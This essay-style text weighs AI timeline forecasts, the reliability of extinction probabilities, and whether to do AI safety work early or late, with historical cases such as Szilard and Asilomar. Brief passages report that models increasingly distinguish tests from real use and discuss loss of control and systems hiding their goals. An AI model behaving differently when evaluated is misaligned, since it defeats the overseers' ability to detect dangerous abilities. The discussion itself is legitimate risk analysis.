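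The four AI questions overlap a good deal, since a model that is good at one test tends to be good at the others. The experts' greater accuracy on them is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the experts were also closer to the truth about extinction. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found correlations close to zero between individuals' accuracy and their views of long-term risk. A good record on questions about the next two or three years is thus very little help in deciding whose estimate for 2100 to trust.

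The forecasters scored far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend formula either.

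### Dates that moved

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved in both directions. According to a review by 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters thought in 2020 that AGI was about fifty years away, but by early 2025 they expected it around 2031, nearly forty years sooner than they had first predicted. In July 2026 the Metaculus forecast was October 2032. Anyone who had planned a career around the 2020 forecast would have had to revise that plan.

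Other forecasters expected too much too soon. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has AI taking over AI research in 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of the year. When they graded its predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had been roughly two-thirds as fast as in the scenario. In December 2025, their revised model put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier model had. The scenario's main dates have not passed yet, so it is too early to call them wrong, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues became less confident in them within a year.

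Most forecasters underestimated how quickly test scores would rise, while a small group that expected very rapid progress overestimated how quickly those gains would lead to automated research. It is therefore unsafe to assume either that AI will always progress faster than forecast or that it will always be twenty years away.

The institute now surveys a standing group of several hundred specialists, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Both dates are at least 14 years later than the Metaculus date, but the panel used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly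 non-physical occupation, so the gap may reflect different questions as much as different expectations. Josh Rosenberg, who runs the institute, has said that most forecasters still seem to be substantially underestimating progress in capabilities, which is a reason to treat the 2050 date with some suspicion.

### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of extinction are much less reliable than forecasts of test scores, and that governments should not base policy on extinction forecasts. They say there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

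Forecasters can count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and industrial accidents as past cases, but none of these is evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. Forecasters can also calculate a probability from a theory. Astronomers do something like this for asteroids. They use thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones strike, and they can work out how much energy would cause a global disaster. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government, so AI forecasters rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

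Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record, though often the reason people trust a judgement, could never establish skill at estimating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she reports 1% for anything less likely, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Suppose they answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only about one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and on those her habit worsens her score by about a hundredth of a point under the standard logarithmic scoring rule. Averaged over all questions, her score is therefore worse by about a ten-thousandth of a point per question, while luck moves each score by about 0.3. Showing that she was the worse forecaster would take on the order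 of a hundred million forecasts.

The number is so large partly because of how the example is set up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, and all the questions concerned events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. The more serious obstacle is that nobody has a thousand events that resemble human extinction by AI, and better scoring can't fix that.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why forecasters might guess too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict AI.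 That is a reasonable principle for a government considering limits on people's freedom, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the risk. One reader asked how, if the uncertainty is that deep, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would increase the risk.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that numerical forecasts make people accountable because others can see who is consistently accurate about AI progress. This is right about forecasts of capabilities, but it doesn't apply to the extinction figures, because forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their views about 2100.

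Another reader of the essay commented that astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming nobody tries to deflect it, but that AI has no similar baseline because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. Some teams in the tournament expected less risk partly because the AI safety field was growing. If someone choosing a career sees a low estimate and decides safety work isn't needed, they may be relying on the forecasters' assumption that other people will do it.

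So a figure such as 3% or 0.38% is a summary of some people's opinions, and a government that restricted AI because of that figure alone would struggle to justify the decision. But the argument doesn't show that the risk is small. It also isn't aimed at donors or people choosing jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts may help private decision-makers, and a donor doesn't have to justify a gift to every reasonable citizen.

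### Does deep uncertainty favour safety?

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen says he thinks nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody who saw the first printing presses or the first use of fossil fuels knew what they would lead to. He recommends "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also warns that thinking about the subject for a long time makes people gloomier, because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a complicated new society might hold together.

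Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to conclude that things will be fine because nobody knows what will happen. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching, nobody would know what to expect, and that would not be reassuring.

Alexander considered several ways to make Cowen's argument work. One is to use a base rate: people have made a hundred or so major inventions, and none has wiped out humanity. But whenever a more intelligent human species has appeared, the species before it has died out. The first comparison suggests a risk of about 0% and the second about 100%, and we can't choose between them using base rates alone. Another way is to say that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance, but anyone can lower that number by inventing more outcomes. Alexander also rejected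 the idea that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it. He gave the example of some doctors early in the Covid-19 pandemic, who reassured people that there was no human-to-human transmission because studies of it were lacking.

Alexander's own rule has a similar weakness. He says that someone with no information about a claim should give it a 50% probability. But "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes little" can't all have a 50% chance, so the answer depends on how someone divides up the future, just as it does when they count scenarios. Deep uncertainty can't justify his 33% any more than it can justify zero. As a comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* points out, radical uncertainty ought to make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

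Alexander refutes the inference that AI will be safe because nobody can predict what it will do, but Cowen had another argument that doesn't depend on it. He thinks the long period of calm that Americans have lived through is ending whatever happens, so stopping AI wouldn't preserve a safe, familiar world. That argument is about whether to slow AI down and doesn't count against making it safer. Cowen supports "constructive work" on alignment and has funded some of it. His agnosticism counts against confident predictions of doom, and against plans that only make sense if one of those predictions is true.

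### Is forecasting worth the money?

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026) argues that funders should spend less on forecasting. Its author, who was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, estimates that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting platforms, tournaments and tools. He says work on other causes has helped families escape poverty and freed hens from cages, but he knows of almost no case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision about something that matters. He thinks people keep funding forecasting because it is fun and has become part of their culture, and because moving a prediction market from 57% to 53% feels useful even if nobody will act on the difference.

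Rosenberg replied that forecasting research has influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American national security officials, but that he can't make most of the details public. His clearest public example is a call for proposals for better AI benchmarks. The 2022 tournament helped inspire it, after participants predicted that models would soon reach the top of existing benchmarks. He also argued that people already make large decisions based on AI forecasts, including what career to choose, so it is worth spending a small fraction of the money to find out whose forecasts are any good.

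Critics in the discussion weren't satisfied. One pointed out that research can influence a decision without improving it. The same critic concluded that, since almost all of Rosenberg's examples concern AI, this research should have to compete for money with other AI safety projects. Rosenberg broadly accepted the comparison.

The essay shows that there is little public evidence of benefit, so donors can fairly ask for more. Confidential successes, even if they are real, can't settle the matter for outsiders. But the tournament did produce useful evidence that neither experts nor superforecasters had reliable foresight about AI. Getting that result took several years and a large, expensive study, and it should make people less willing to stake a career on one predicted date.

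### What a planner can use

A range of dates is more useful than a single one. The Metaculus and panel forecasts make it reasonable to take both the early 2030s and the 2050s seriously, and Toby Ord's "broad timelines" cover an even wider span. Someone choosing a project can ask what it would achieve if transformative AI arrived in 2029, 2035 or 2050, and be wary if it would be valuable in only one of those cases.

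Precise probabilities of extinction may matter less than the arguments about them suggest. Hadshar reports that the tournament's surveys had participants divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among several existential risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI, although their estimates of the probability of extinction differed by a factor of eight. The superforecasters ended up putting nuclear weapons first only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. But nobody asked participants to compare AI with malaria or factory farming, and a factor of eight could be decisive for that choice.

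Well-chosen warning signs can help when people can't agree on a probability. The most and least worried participants in the tournament largely agreed about 45 shorter-run indicators, so most of those indicators will do little to show which side is right about extinction. High test scores are a poor warning sign for the same reason. Based on the forecasters' arguments, better signs include operators handing control of critical systems to AI and new abilities arriving in sudden jumps. A planner can decide in advance how to respond to either. The tournament's question about whether Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists may also be informative, since superforecasters gave it a 1% chance and experts 9%.

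Short-run forecasts are the most dependable, and they are getting cheaper. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to overtake superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests that even the earliest of these dates may be too late. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the result in *Not So Fast* and notes that Metaculus's professional forecasters still beat AI systems by a large margin in its quarterly contests. Either way, a funder can already get a decent forecast of the next year or two by taking the median of several forecasters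 and comparing it with the current trend. A forecast of that length can inform a decision to renew a grant, but not a decision to begin a forty-year career.

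## Would the same effort be worth more later?

Someone who believes AI is dangerous, but can't tell when the danger will arrive, may decide to wait. A donor can invest the money, and a student can train in something else, until it is clearer what needs doing. In the formula for the value of a piece of work, waiting should raise A, the chance that the work is aimed at the right part of the problem. It also lowers P, because the problem may no longer be open by the time the work produces results.

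### Nearsightedness and the reasons to start early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord set out reasons for working earlier and for working later. He imagined someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that AI was not the main danger, or that she had worked on an unimportant part of it. Ordinary AI researchers might have solved her problem anyway, or regulating research might have mattered more than designing safe systems. None of this would be her fault, but she would have achieved more by working later, when she knew more.

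Ord calls the cause *nearsightedness*. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to reduce it. Other things being equal, an hour of work on existential risk is therefore worth more the later it is done, but Ord gave four reasons why other things are not equal.

*Course setting* means finding out that a group is heading in the wrong direction and redirecting it. For example, effective altruists might be training specialists in one risk when they should be building more general skills. They would waste less effort if they discovered this early.

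*Self-improvement* is anything that makes a person or organisation more capable for a long time and takes little upkeep. A degree is worth more at the start of a career than near the end, because there is more time to use it. Political influence, good management, and measures that make a movement less likely to collapse are also worth more early, for the same reason.

*Growth* means using labour now to get more labour later. Recruitment can do this faster than investment. Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement early could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. Growth levels off once a movement has reached the people most inclined to join. Ord also warned that growing too quickly could change a movement's values or cause it to fall apart.

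The last reason is *serial depth*, the number of steps that must be done one after another. Builders can't start the tenth floor before they finish the ninth, however many builders there are. If alignment needs a long series of discoveries, each resting on the one before, a thousand researchers who start late may achieve less than a few who start early. Ord was least certain about this factor. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how far ahead research on existential risk would need to begin.

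Money, skills, influence and supporters keep most of their value if priorities change, whereas research on one specific danger may lose nearly all of it. Ord therefore recommended building up general resources first and doing most of the specialist research later. He guessed that specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. The early research might address the wrong risk or take the wrong approach, other people might have done it anyway, or later tools (including AI systems) might make it much easier. He thought early work on growth or course setting could plausibly be worth ten times as much as the same work done later. He allowed that some specific research should come early because of its effect on course setting and growth. Such research could test whether a risk is credible, win academic respect or give a movement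 something concrete to show its donors.

Ord didn't derive either factor of ten from data, and both depended on how much time was left. He relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. That left about 25 years, and he proposed spending the first ten, which ended in 2024, mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth. Ord's own median for transformative AI is now 2038. The two dates refer to slightly different events but are only two years apart, so the time remaining has halved. His analysis now supports specialist work much more strongly than when he wrote it.

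### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, is more sceptical of early work. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that AI would deserve a fair amount of effort at some point but that this probably wasn't the time. He argued that people will know more about the problem later and, if they save their resources, will have more to spend on it. He therefore wanted anyone who favoured early work to show why AI should be an exception.

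Hanson asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. Founding a field of nuclear strategy then would have been absurd. A field is worth building shortly before anyone needs it, so work should start when the time remaining is roughly the time the field takes to build.

He also argued that people solve most problems after seeing small versions of them. Each car crash is local and kills few people, so engineers could wait for real crashes before working out how to prevent them. Engineers sometimes analyse disasters that have never happened, but they need a design to work from. At a nuclear plant, they can ask what would happen if a particular pipe burst. Nobody could do the same for an AI system that existed only as an abstract description.

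*Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), an essay on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, described the future he would expect if AI resembled earlier technologies such as energy and transport. Many competing firms would sell similar systems, which would improve gradually. A taxi company whose scheduling software stopped sending cars to passengers would notice and replace it. An AI running a whole company or army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies, but people already have ways of dealing with managers and generals who stop obeying, and liability insurance could compensate bystanders. Hanson saw little point in planning how to control AI before anyone had seen it do jobs where losing control would matter, and he argued that money invested now would pay for far more analysis later.

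He thought some people should still work on the problem, since somebody has to keep asking whether the time has come. In the interview he suggested that between 10 and 100 people could think generally about what might go wrong, and that they might set up a tracking system to signal when to start work in earnest. He also worried about false alarms. Enthusiasts have said for fifty years that space colonisation is about to begin, and the public has learned to ignore them. If people hear too many premature warnings about AI, they may ignore a later one that is justified.

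### Does it matter whether progress is lumpy?

Hanson accepts one argument for starting early. It depends on *lumpiness*, the degree to which progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. Suppose that human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If a single discovery will produce it, it has a 1 in 200 chance of arriving in any given year, without warning, so all the preparation has to happen beforehand. If it requires many small advances, it might arrive 10% earlier or later than expected, and people will see it coming.

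He thought small advances were the norm. In every academic field, the few highly cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations. The best locomotives have improved in many modest steps since about 1800. He agreed that AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players at the board game Go, looked like a jump, but he thought computing had seen similar jumps over the previous 70 years. He said he would change his mind if someone showed that a better architecture could make one system 10 or 100 times better than its rivals.

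The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* (2019) that the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, stayed open for about a century until Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. The Wright brothers flew while prestigious experts were still trying and failing. Citations in mathematics and engineering are spread out in the way Hanson describes, yet both fields have had sudden breakthroughs. This is a good answer to the citation argument, because citations show how credit is divided across a field and are little help in predicting when somebody will cross a particular threshold. The locomotive record is better evidence because it measures performance directly.

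Byrnes also denied that smooth progress would make waiting safe. If advanced AI takes N years to build and learning to make it safe takes N + 5, people are in trouble however gradual the progress is. With N at 20, safety research that starts today finishes five years late, and research that starts in year 15 finishes twenty years late. He imagined a decade or two of worsening accidents in which engineers could reproduce each failure but not fix it, or could fix it only by making the system less useful, while some countries regulated AI and others pressed on. Hanson's car-crash example assumes that seeing a failure is most of what engineers need to prevent the next one, which may not hold for AI. But the five extra years are also an assumption, and nobody has shown that safety research will take longer than building the systems.

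Byrnes argued that some choices can't wait, because the lines of research people pursue now affect what kind of AI they eventually build, and some kinds may be much harder to make safe. Researchers could fairly easily agree to abandon a dangerous approach that was decades from success, but they would have little hope of stopping everyone from running finished code that was already public. This justifies early work only if someone can recognise the dangerous approach decades in advance, and our nearsightedness about the future is a reason to doubt that anyone can.

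Much of the disagreement in 2019 was about when human-level AI would arrive. Hanson thought it was at least a century away, and perhaps several. Nothing has happened since to refute him, but the forecasts described above now centre on dates between the early 2030s and 2050. Judging by AI governance, building a field takes about a decade. Ord remembers not understanding what the field's founder, Allan Dafoe, was talking about when they met ten years ago, and hundreds of people now work in it. If transformative AI is likely to arrive around 2038, Hanson's rule about matching timescales suggests that people should be building such fields now.

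Hanson's demand for concrete systems also rules out less work than it used to. In 2019 he said it was a fine time to work on problems people already faced, such as hackers and faked videos. Researchers can now study capable AI agents and real incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face. His objection still applies to work on systems far beyond any that exist. His case for dealing with problems as they appear has become weaker, because it requires problems to be visible while they are small. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. They also judge that current systems can't permanently escape human control, as Hanson would have expected.

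### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a donor can spend $1 million on alignment research now or invest it for 15 years at 5% a year after inflation, which would turn it into about $2.08 million. Suppose also that research funded now has a 10% chance of being aimed at the right problem, and research funded in 15 years has a 50% chance. The donor can then expect $0.1 million of well-aimed work from funding research now and $1.04 million from waiting, about ten times as much. Better aim accounts for a factor of five and interest for a factor of about two.

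Adding a 30% chance that 15 years is too long to wait lowers the value of waiting to $0.73 million, still seven times the value of acting now. With no other changes, acting now would be worth more only if that chance were above 90%.

| Use of the $1 million | Calculation | Well-aimed work, in $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Research now | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Research in 15 years | 2.08 × 0.5 | 1.04 |
| The same, with a 30% chance of being too late | 2.08 × 0.5 × 0.7 | 0.73 |
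| Recruitment now that brings ten times as much labour in 15 years | 10 × 0.5 × 0.7 | 3.50 |

Growth in the movement can reverse the result. In the last row, the donor spends the money on training and recruitment, and after 15 years the recruits do ten times as much work as the original sum would have bought. That requires growth of about 17% a year, which is fast but within the range Ord thought possible before a movement plateaus. Recruitment beats saving whenever it multiplies the money by more than 2.08, because the recruits can choose their problem as late as the saver can. This is a reason to spend now on training and recruitment, but it doesn't support funding specific research.

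Serial depth can be a reason to fund specific research now. Suppose the work needs 20 years of steps that must be done in sequence, and transformative AI arrives in 25 years. A project that starts now finishes five years before then. One that starts in 15 years finishes ten years too late, and the extra $1.08 million can't speed it up. But with the figures in the table, research now is the better choice only if the donor is at least about 86% sure that the work is like this.

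The table leaves out crowding. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) took the opposite default to Ord's, arguing that earlier work is better, all else being equal. He reasoned that nobody knows when each risk will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will work on these risks in future. If returns are logarithmic and the field is ten times larger in 15 years, a dollar will then do a tenth as much good. That would reduce the $0.73 million to $0.07 million, slightly less than the value of research now. Tenfold growth is quite possible, since the field grew by roughly that much between 2018 and 2025.

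*Allocating risk mitigation across time* applies this reasoning to AI. People may be underinvesting in scenarios where AI comes soon, even if those scenarios are unlikely, because nobody will have time to address them later. If AI comes late, many other people will have a chance to prepare.

The example also fits donors better than researchers, because a person can't save years of labour and get more of them back later. Someone who wants to work on AI risk later has to spend the meantime on self-improvement or earning money, or else do other useful work and accept that those years won't go towards AI risk.

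### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar choice between acting too early and waiting too long, which Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma* in their report. It is closely related to the Collingridge dilemma, an older observation that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what its effects will be.

The reasons given for the dilemma have changed a little. An earlier version, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), warned that waiting could make it impossible to reduce the danger, for instance if AI abilities made a sudden leap. Hanson already accepts that exception. The 2026 version puts more weight on how slowly evidence arrives. AI abilities change quickly, but data about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. By that reasoning, the dilemma can arise even if progress is smooth, as long as it is faster than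 the research that measures its effects.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applied the dilemma to loss of control, a risk whose probability experts dispute especially sharply. If the risk is substantial, people will need to prepare in advance by doing a great deal of technical work and building the ability to test and govern AI. Waiting until the risk was clear might not leave enough time, at least if progress were extremely rapid and systems commonly hid their real goals. According to the same passage, policymakers should also weigh the costs of preparing and the possibility that the danger never materialises. The report gives conditions under which waiting would be a mistake but does not claim that those conditions hold.

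A company can wait for more evidence about some risks and act early on others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda for a company building frontier AI, accepts that progress doesn't usually involve large jumps while computing power and other inputs grow steadily. It puts off work on some risks until there is more evidence about the abilities that would cause them, because that evidence may show that the worry was unfounded or suggest a better approach. But it rejects a policy of "observe and mitigate" for severe harms, even though precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire. This roughly limits Hanson's approach to the cases where it works best, when people can recover from the first failure.

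Someone also has to collect the evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments that demand too much proof before acting will systematically neglect some risks. It adds that industries have used such demands to delay regulation before, as in the debates over tobacco and fossil fuels. It argues that regulation should first aim to find, study and debate the risks, and lists 15 goals that would help. In Ord's terms this is course setting, which is worth more the earlier it happens.

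Hanson also wants people to watch for problems, so the practical disagreement is largely about how many people are needed. He thought 100 would probably be enough for general thinking about future problems. Testing frontier models, investigating incidents and checking companies' claims about their own products probably takes many more people, and those jobs now make up a sizeable part of AI risk work.

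### When safety knowledge protects against every later danger

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model of timing over a much shorter period. The model covers a single AI company during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the best human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The company gives 50% of its computing power to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

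The danger at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, and Ḟ is how fast it is rising. h is the monthly risk from the existence of a model that capable, and k is the risk from each further gain in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Because S is in the exponent, raising it by about 0.69 halves the danger at every later moment. A discovery reduces the danger for sixteen months if it is made in month 2, but for only one if it is made in month 17. Adding up λ over the whole period gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

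Gan then compares several ways of moving computing power from customers to safety. All except full speed reduce the value customers would have received during the period by the same amount, 11.5%.

| Plan | Share of computing power for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8% for the first 30% of the rise in capability, then 5% | 52.1% |
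| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% by the halfway point | 51.0% |

Making the same sacrifice earlier lowers the risk by more than six percentage points. Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger ahead. Customers also lose less by giving up computing power early, when the company has less of it and its models are weaker.

The 75% is an assumption Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%. If going at full speed carried a 25% risk instead, the twelve-stage plan would reduce it to about 14%. In the main version of the model, safety knowledge never goes out of date, it works as well on strong AI models as on weak ones, and the danger ends when the takeoff period does. A month of safety research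 with the same share of computing power is also as productive at the start as at the end.

Those assumptions about knowledge largely remove nearsightedness, but Gan also relaxes them. For the best plan to shift computing power from customers to safety over the takeoff period, safety research would have to become more than three times as productive during that period, and even that might not be enough. Ord's guess implied a tenfold difference, but he was comparing research done decades apart. Gan also compares a constant share chosen before a company knows how productive safety research is, or how well the results will carry over to stronger models, with the best constant share chosen with full knowledge. At this budget, choosing without that knowledge lost at most 0.15 percentage points, provided that safety research did not also make the models more capable.

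So within the model, there is little to gain from waiting to learn more. But the people in the model already have systems that can automate coding, and they know which danger they are trying to reduce. The result supports putting a lot of effort into safety at the start of such a period and having trained people ready. It is much weaker evidence about whether somebody should have worked on alignment twenty years earlier.

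### Planning for both early and late arrival

In March 2026, twelve years after his first essay on timing, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI in *Broad Timelines*, with an 80% chance that it would arrive 3 to 100 years after he was writing. He thinks most people should have a similarly wide range, because well-informed experts disagree and many of them are very uncertain. Kokotajlo, of *AI 2027*, thought 2028 was the single most likely year for AI to match top experts at almost all mental work, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then and a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years.

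Ord rejects waiting until it is clearer when transformative AI will arrive. He expects the uncertainty to last until it is almost here, when only hasty and blunt responses will be possible. He compares an official who picks whichever date is most convenient to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He argues that governments, universities and charities should prepare more for early arrival, because the world would be least ready for it.

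He has nearly the opposite worry about people who already work on AI risk. They may have gone beyond insuring against early arrival and begun to bet on it, though he admits he can't see everything they are doing. By 2035 the leading companies, the main AI methods and the governments in power could all be different, so plans that depend on today's details may be useless. People who spent years warning of imminent change might also have lost credibility, a concern close to Hanson's about false alarms.

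Betting on early arrival also rules out projects that take years to have an effect. After Ord published *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, he thought there wasn't time to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps roughly 80% of its expected value. The same arithmetic applies to a five-year doctorate that begins in 2026. Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities, now has more than 10,000 members, and he estimates that it has achieved thousands of times as much as he could have done alone.

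Ord now gives more weight to one reason for doing direct work soon, which is that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected today than they will be later. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance that a slow project will finish too late. Even so, he guesses that someone whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should choose it about half the time, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next one.

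## Has early work on the dangers of other technologies paid off?

People have tried to head off the dangers of new technologies before, so we can judge the case for anticipatory work (work on a problem before anyone can observe it) partly by their results, not only by models and guesses. The literature on these attempts starts from a reason for pessimism, the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, when a chemist traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust in the 1950s, Americans already owned tens of millions of cars.

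*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that compares the dilemma with several decades of experience, rejects its extreme version, in which people know too little to act early and can't change anything later. Controlling a risk takes knowledge of it and the power to act, and a lot of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other. For example, nobody could calculate every way a nuclear power station might fail, but a few expert organisations ran the stations and could add many layers of protection. The article attributes about 4,000 projected cancer deaths to the Chernobyl accident, and 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone to pollution from American coal-fired power stations.

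*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) points out that Collingridge himself criticised the dilemma and proposed ways to keep a technology controllable. He favoured decisions that are easy to reverse. This approach requires much less forecasting, because people can keep a design flexible without knowing what will go wrong with it.

### Szilard and the secrecy of fission

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who left Germany in 1933, is the best-known example of a scientist who foresaw a dangerous technology. He patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before anyone built a nuclear weapon. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) summarises a case study of Szilard that Katja Grace wrote for the institute, which wanted to know whether the episode held lessons for AI. Szilard correctly predicted that physicists could set off a chain reaction,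 that a weapon based on one would be thousands of times as powerful as any bomb then in use, and that it might matter in the conflict with Germany.

Szilard's foresight achieved much less than this record suggests. Patents usually make inventions public, so a patent is an odd way to hide an idea. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked a historian of nuclear secrecy what Szilard had meant to do with his. According to AI Impacts, Szilard had persuaded the British War Office by 1936 to accept the patent and keep it secret. It remains unclear whether he wanted to conceal the idea or draw the military's attention to it, and MIRI reports that the patent did neither.

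Szilard had more success persuading other physicists to withhold sensitive results, but this effort largely collapsed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in France, declined to suppress a paper on how many neutrons fission releases. The number mattered because a chain reaction requires each fission to trigger at least one more. His paper led several countries to start weapons programmes.

The secrecy probably slowed the German project in expectation, and it had few downsides apart from delaying publication. But that project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons, so slowing it may have made no difference.

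Writers disagree more about the letter that Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Physics World credits it with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Grace found that it prompted the government to set up an advisory committee on uranium, but that the committee doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration of the work. The letter was also an attempt to get a bomb before Germany did, so even if it worked, it reduced the danger from a German bomb by hastening the danger from an American one. Szilard later opposed using the bomb. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report which argues that he and other scientists on the project failed to influence decisions about it. Langosco accepts that influencing such decisions requires a good understanding of the institutions involved, but isn't fully convinced that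 only decision-makers can reliably do it.

Luck also played a part. Szilard was later glad that he had not started looking for a chain reaction while he lived in Britain, because finding one that early might have given Germany the bomb first.

### Asilomar

In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford University joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. They planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, but Berg decided not to after another scientist raised concerns. The following year, a new method made it far easier to combine DNA from any two organisms, and biologists began to worry that someone would create a bacterium that caused cancer or resisted drugs and let it escape.

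In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists to voluntarily stop certain experiments, and they all did. In February 1975 an international meeting at Asilomar, in California, ended the moratorium and drew up safety rules. These required stricter precautions for riskier experiments and banned a few. The main American funder of medical research made the rules a condition of its grants, and companies followed them voluntarily.

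This was a remarkable success as an exercise in collective restraint, but the dangers turned out to be "close to non-existent", according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), so the rules had almost nothing to prevent. Scientists still dispute whether the participants should have known this at the time. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the call for a moratorium but soon changed his mind and voted against the organisers' document at the end of the meeting. Grace found no strong evidence that disaster had been close, and no strong argument for safety that people at the time should have seen. *Social Control of Technological Risks* allows for a less flattering reading, in which the scientists knew so little that their risk assessment was closer to a ritual and they were just lucky.

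Grace also asked whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Scientists had weakened a strain of *E. coli* to keep it from surviving outside the laboratory, but it was hardier than they believed. She imagined organisms that escape about once a month and safety procedures that halve the rate. The procedures would halve the harm if the organisms cause stomach aches, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if the first escape would destroy civilisation. Modest improvements are therefore worth much less when people can't survive the first failure, as many fear would be the case with advanced AI.

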